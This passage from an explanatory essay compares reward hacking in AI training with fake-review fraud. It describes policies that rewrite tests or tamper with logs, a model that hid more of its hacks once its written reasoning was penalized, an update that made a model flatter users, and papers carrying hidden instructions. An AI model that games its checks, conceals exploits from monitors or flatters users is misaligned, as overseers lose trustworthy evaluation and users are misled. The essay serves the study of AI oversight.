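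That calculation assumes the policy can't touch the tests. Wang and colleagues call it "environment-level" exploitation when a policy rewrites tests, tampers with logs or otherwise interferes with the means of checking it. In principle, no evidence is entirely safe from this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* points out that even a win at Go depends on a computer that somebody could hack.

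This lesson from fake reviews carries over best. It is most useful in programming and mathematics, where running or checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A sympathetic letter or a fair summary of a dispute can't be checked this way, so developers will probably keep using learned evaluators for those.

### Deterrence by law and reputation

Unlike a seller, a policy has no money, account or reputation to lose, and a threat alone doesn't change its parameters.

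Penalties can suppress exploits in training much as large fines deter sellers. Suppose an exploit earns one point when the monitor misses it and loses ten when the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches more than one in 11 attempts, the exploit loses points on average, and training will tend to suppress it. But a seller can read about a fine and decide never to use fake reviews, while a policy has to try the exploit and lose points before the penalty has any effect.

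Penalties also favour whatever escapes detection in both cases, although deterrence itself doesn't fully carry over from fake reviews to model training. Amazon sellers switched from fake accounts to real customers, and when Google put pressure on a model's written reasoning in a small training run, the model left more of its hacks unmentioned. A developer who penalizes everything the monitor catches may end up with a policy whose hacks the monitor can't detect.

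Law and reputation still affect the people around a model. A conference can reject a paper that contains hidden instructions and ban its authors, and other researchers will hear about it. Companies that sell AI models also have reputations to protect. OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users much faster than Amazon deleted most of the suspect reviews in the study by He and colleagues.
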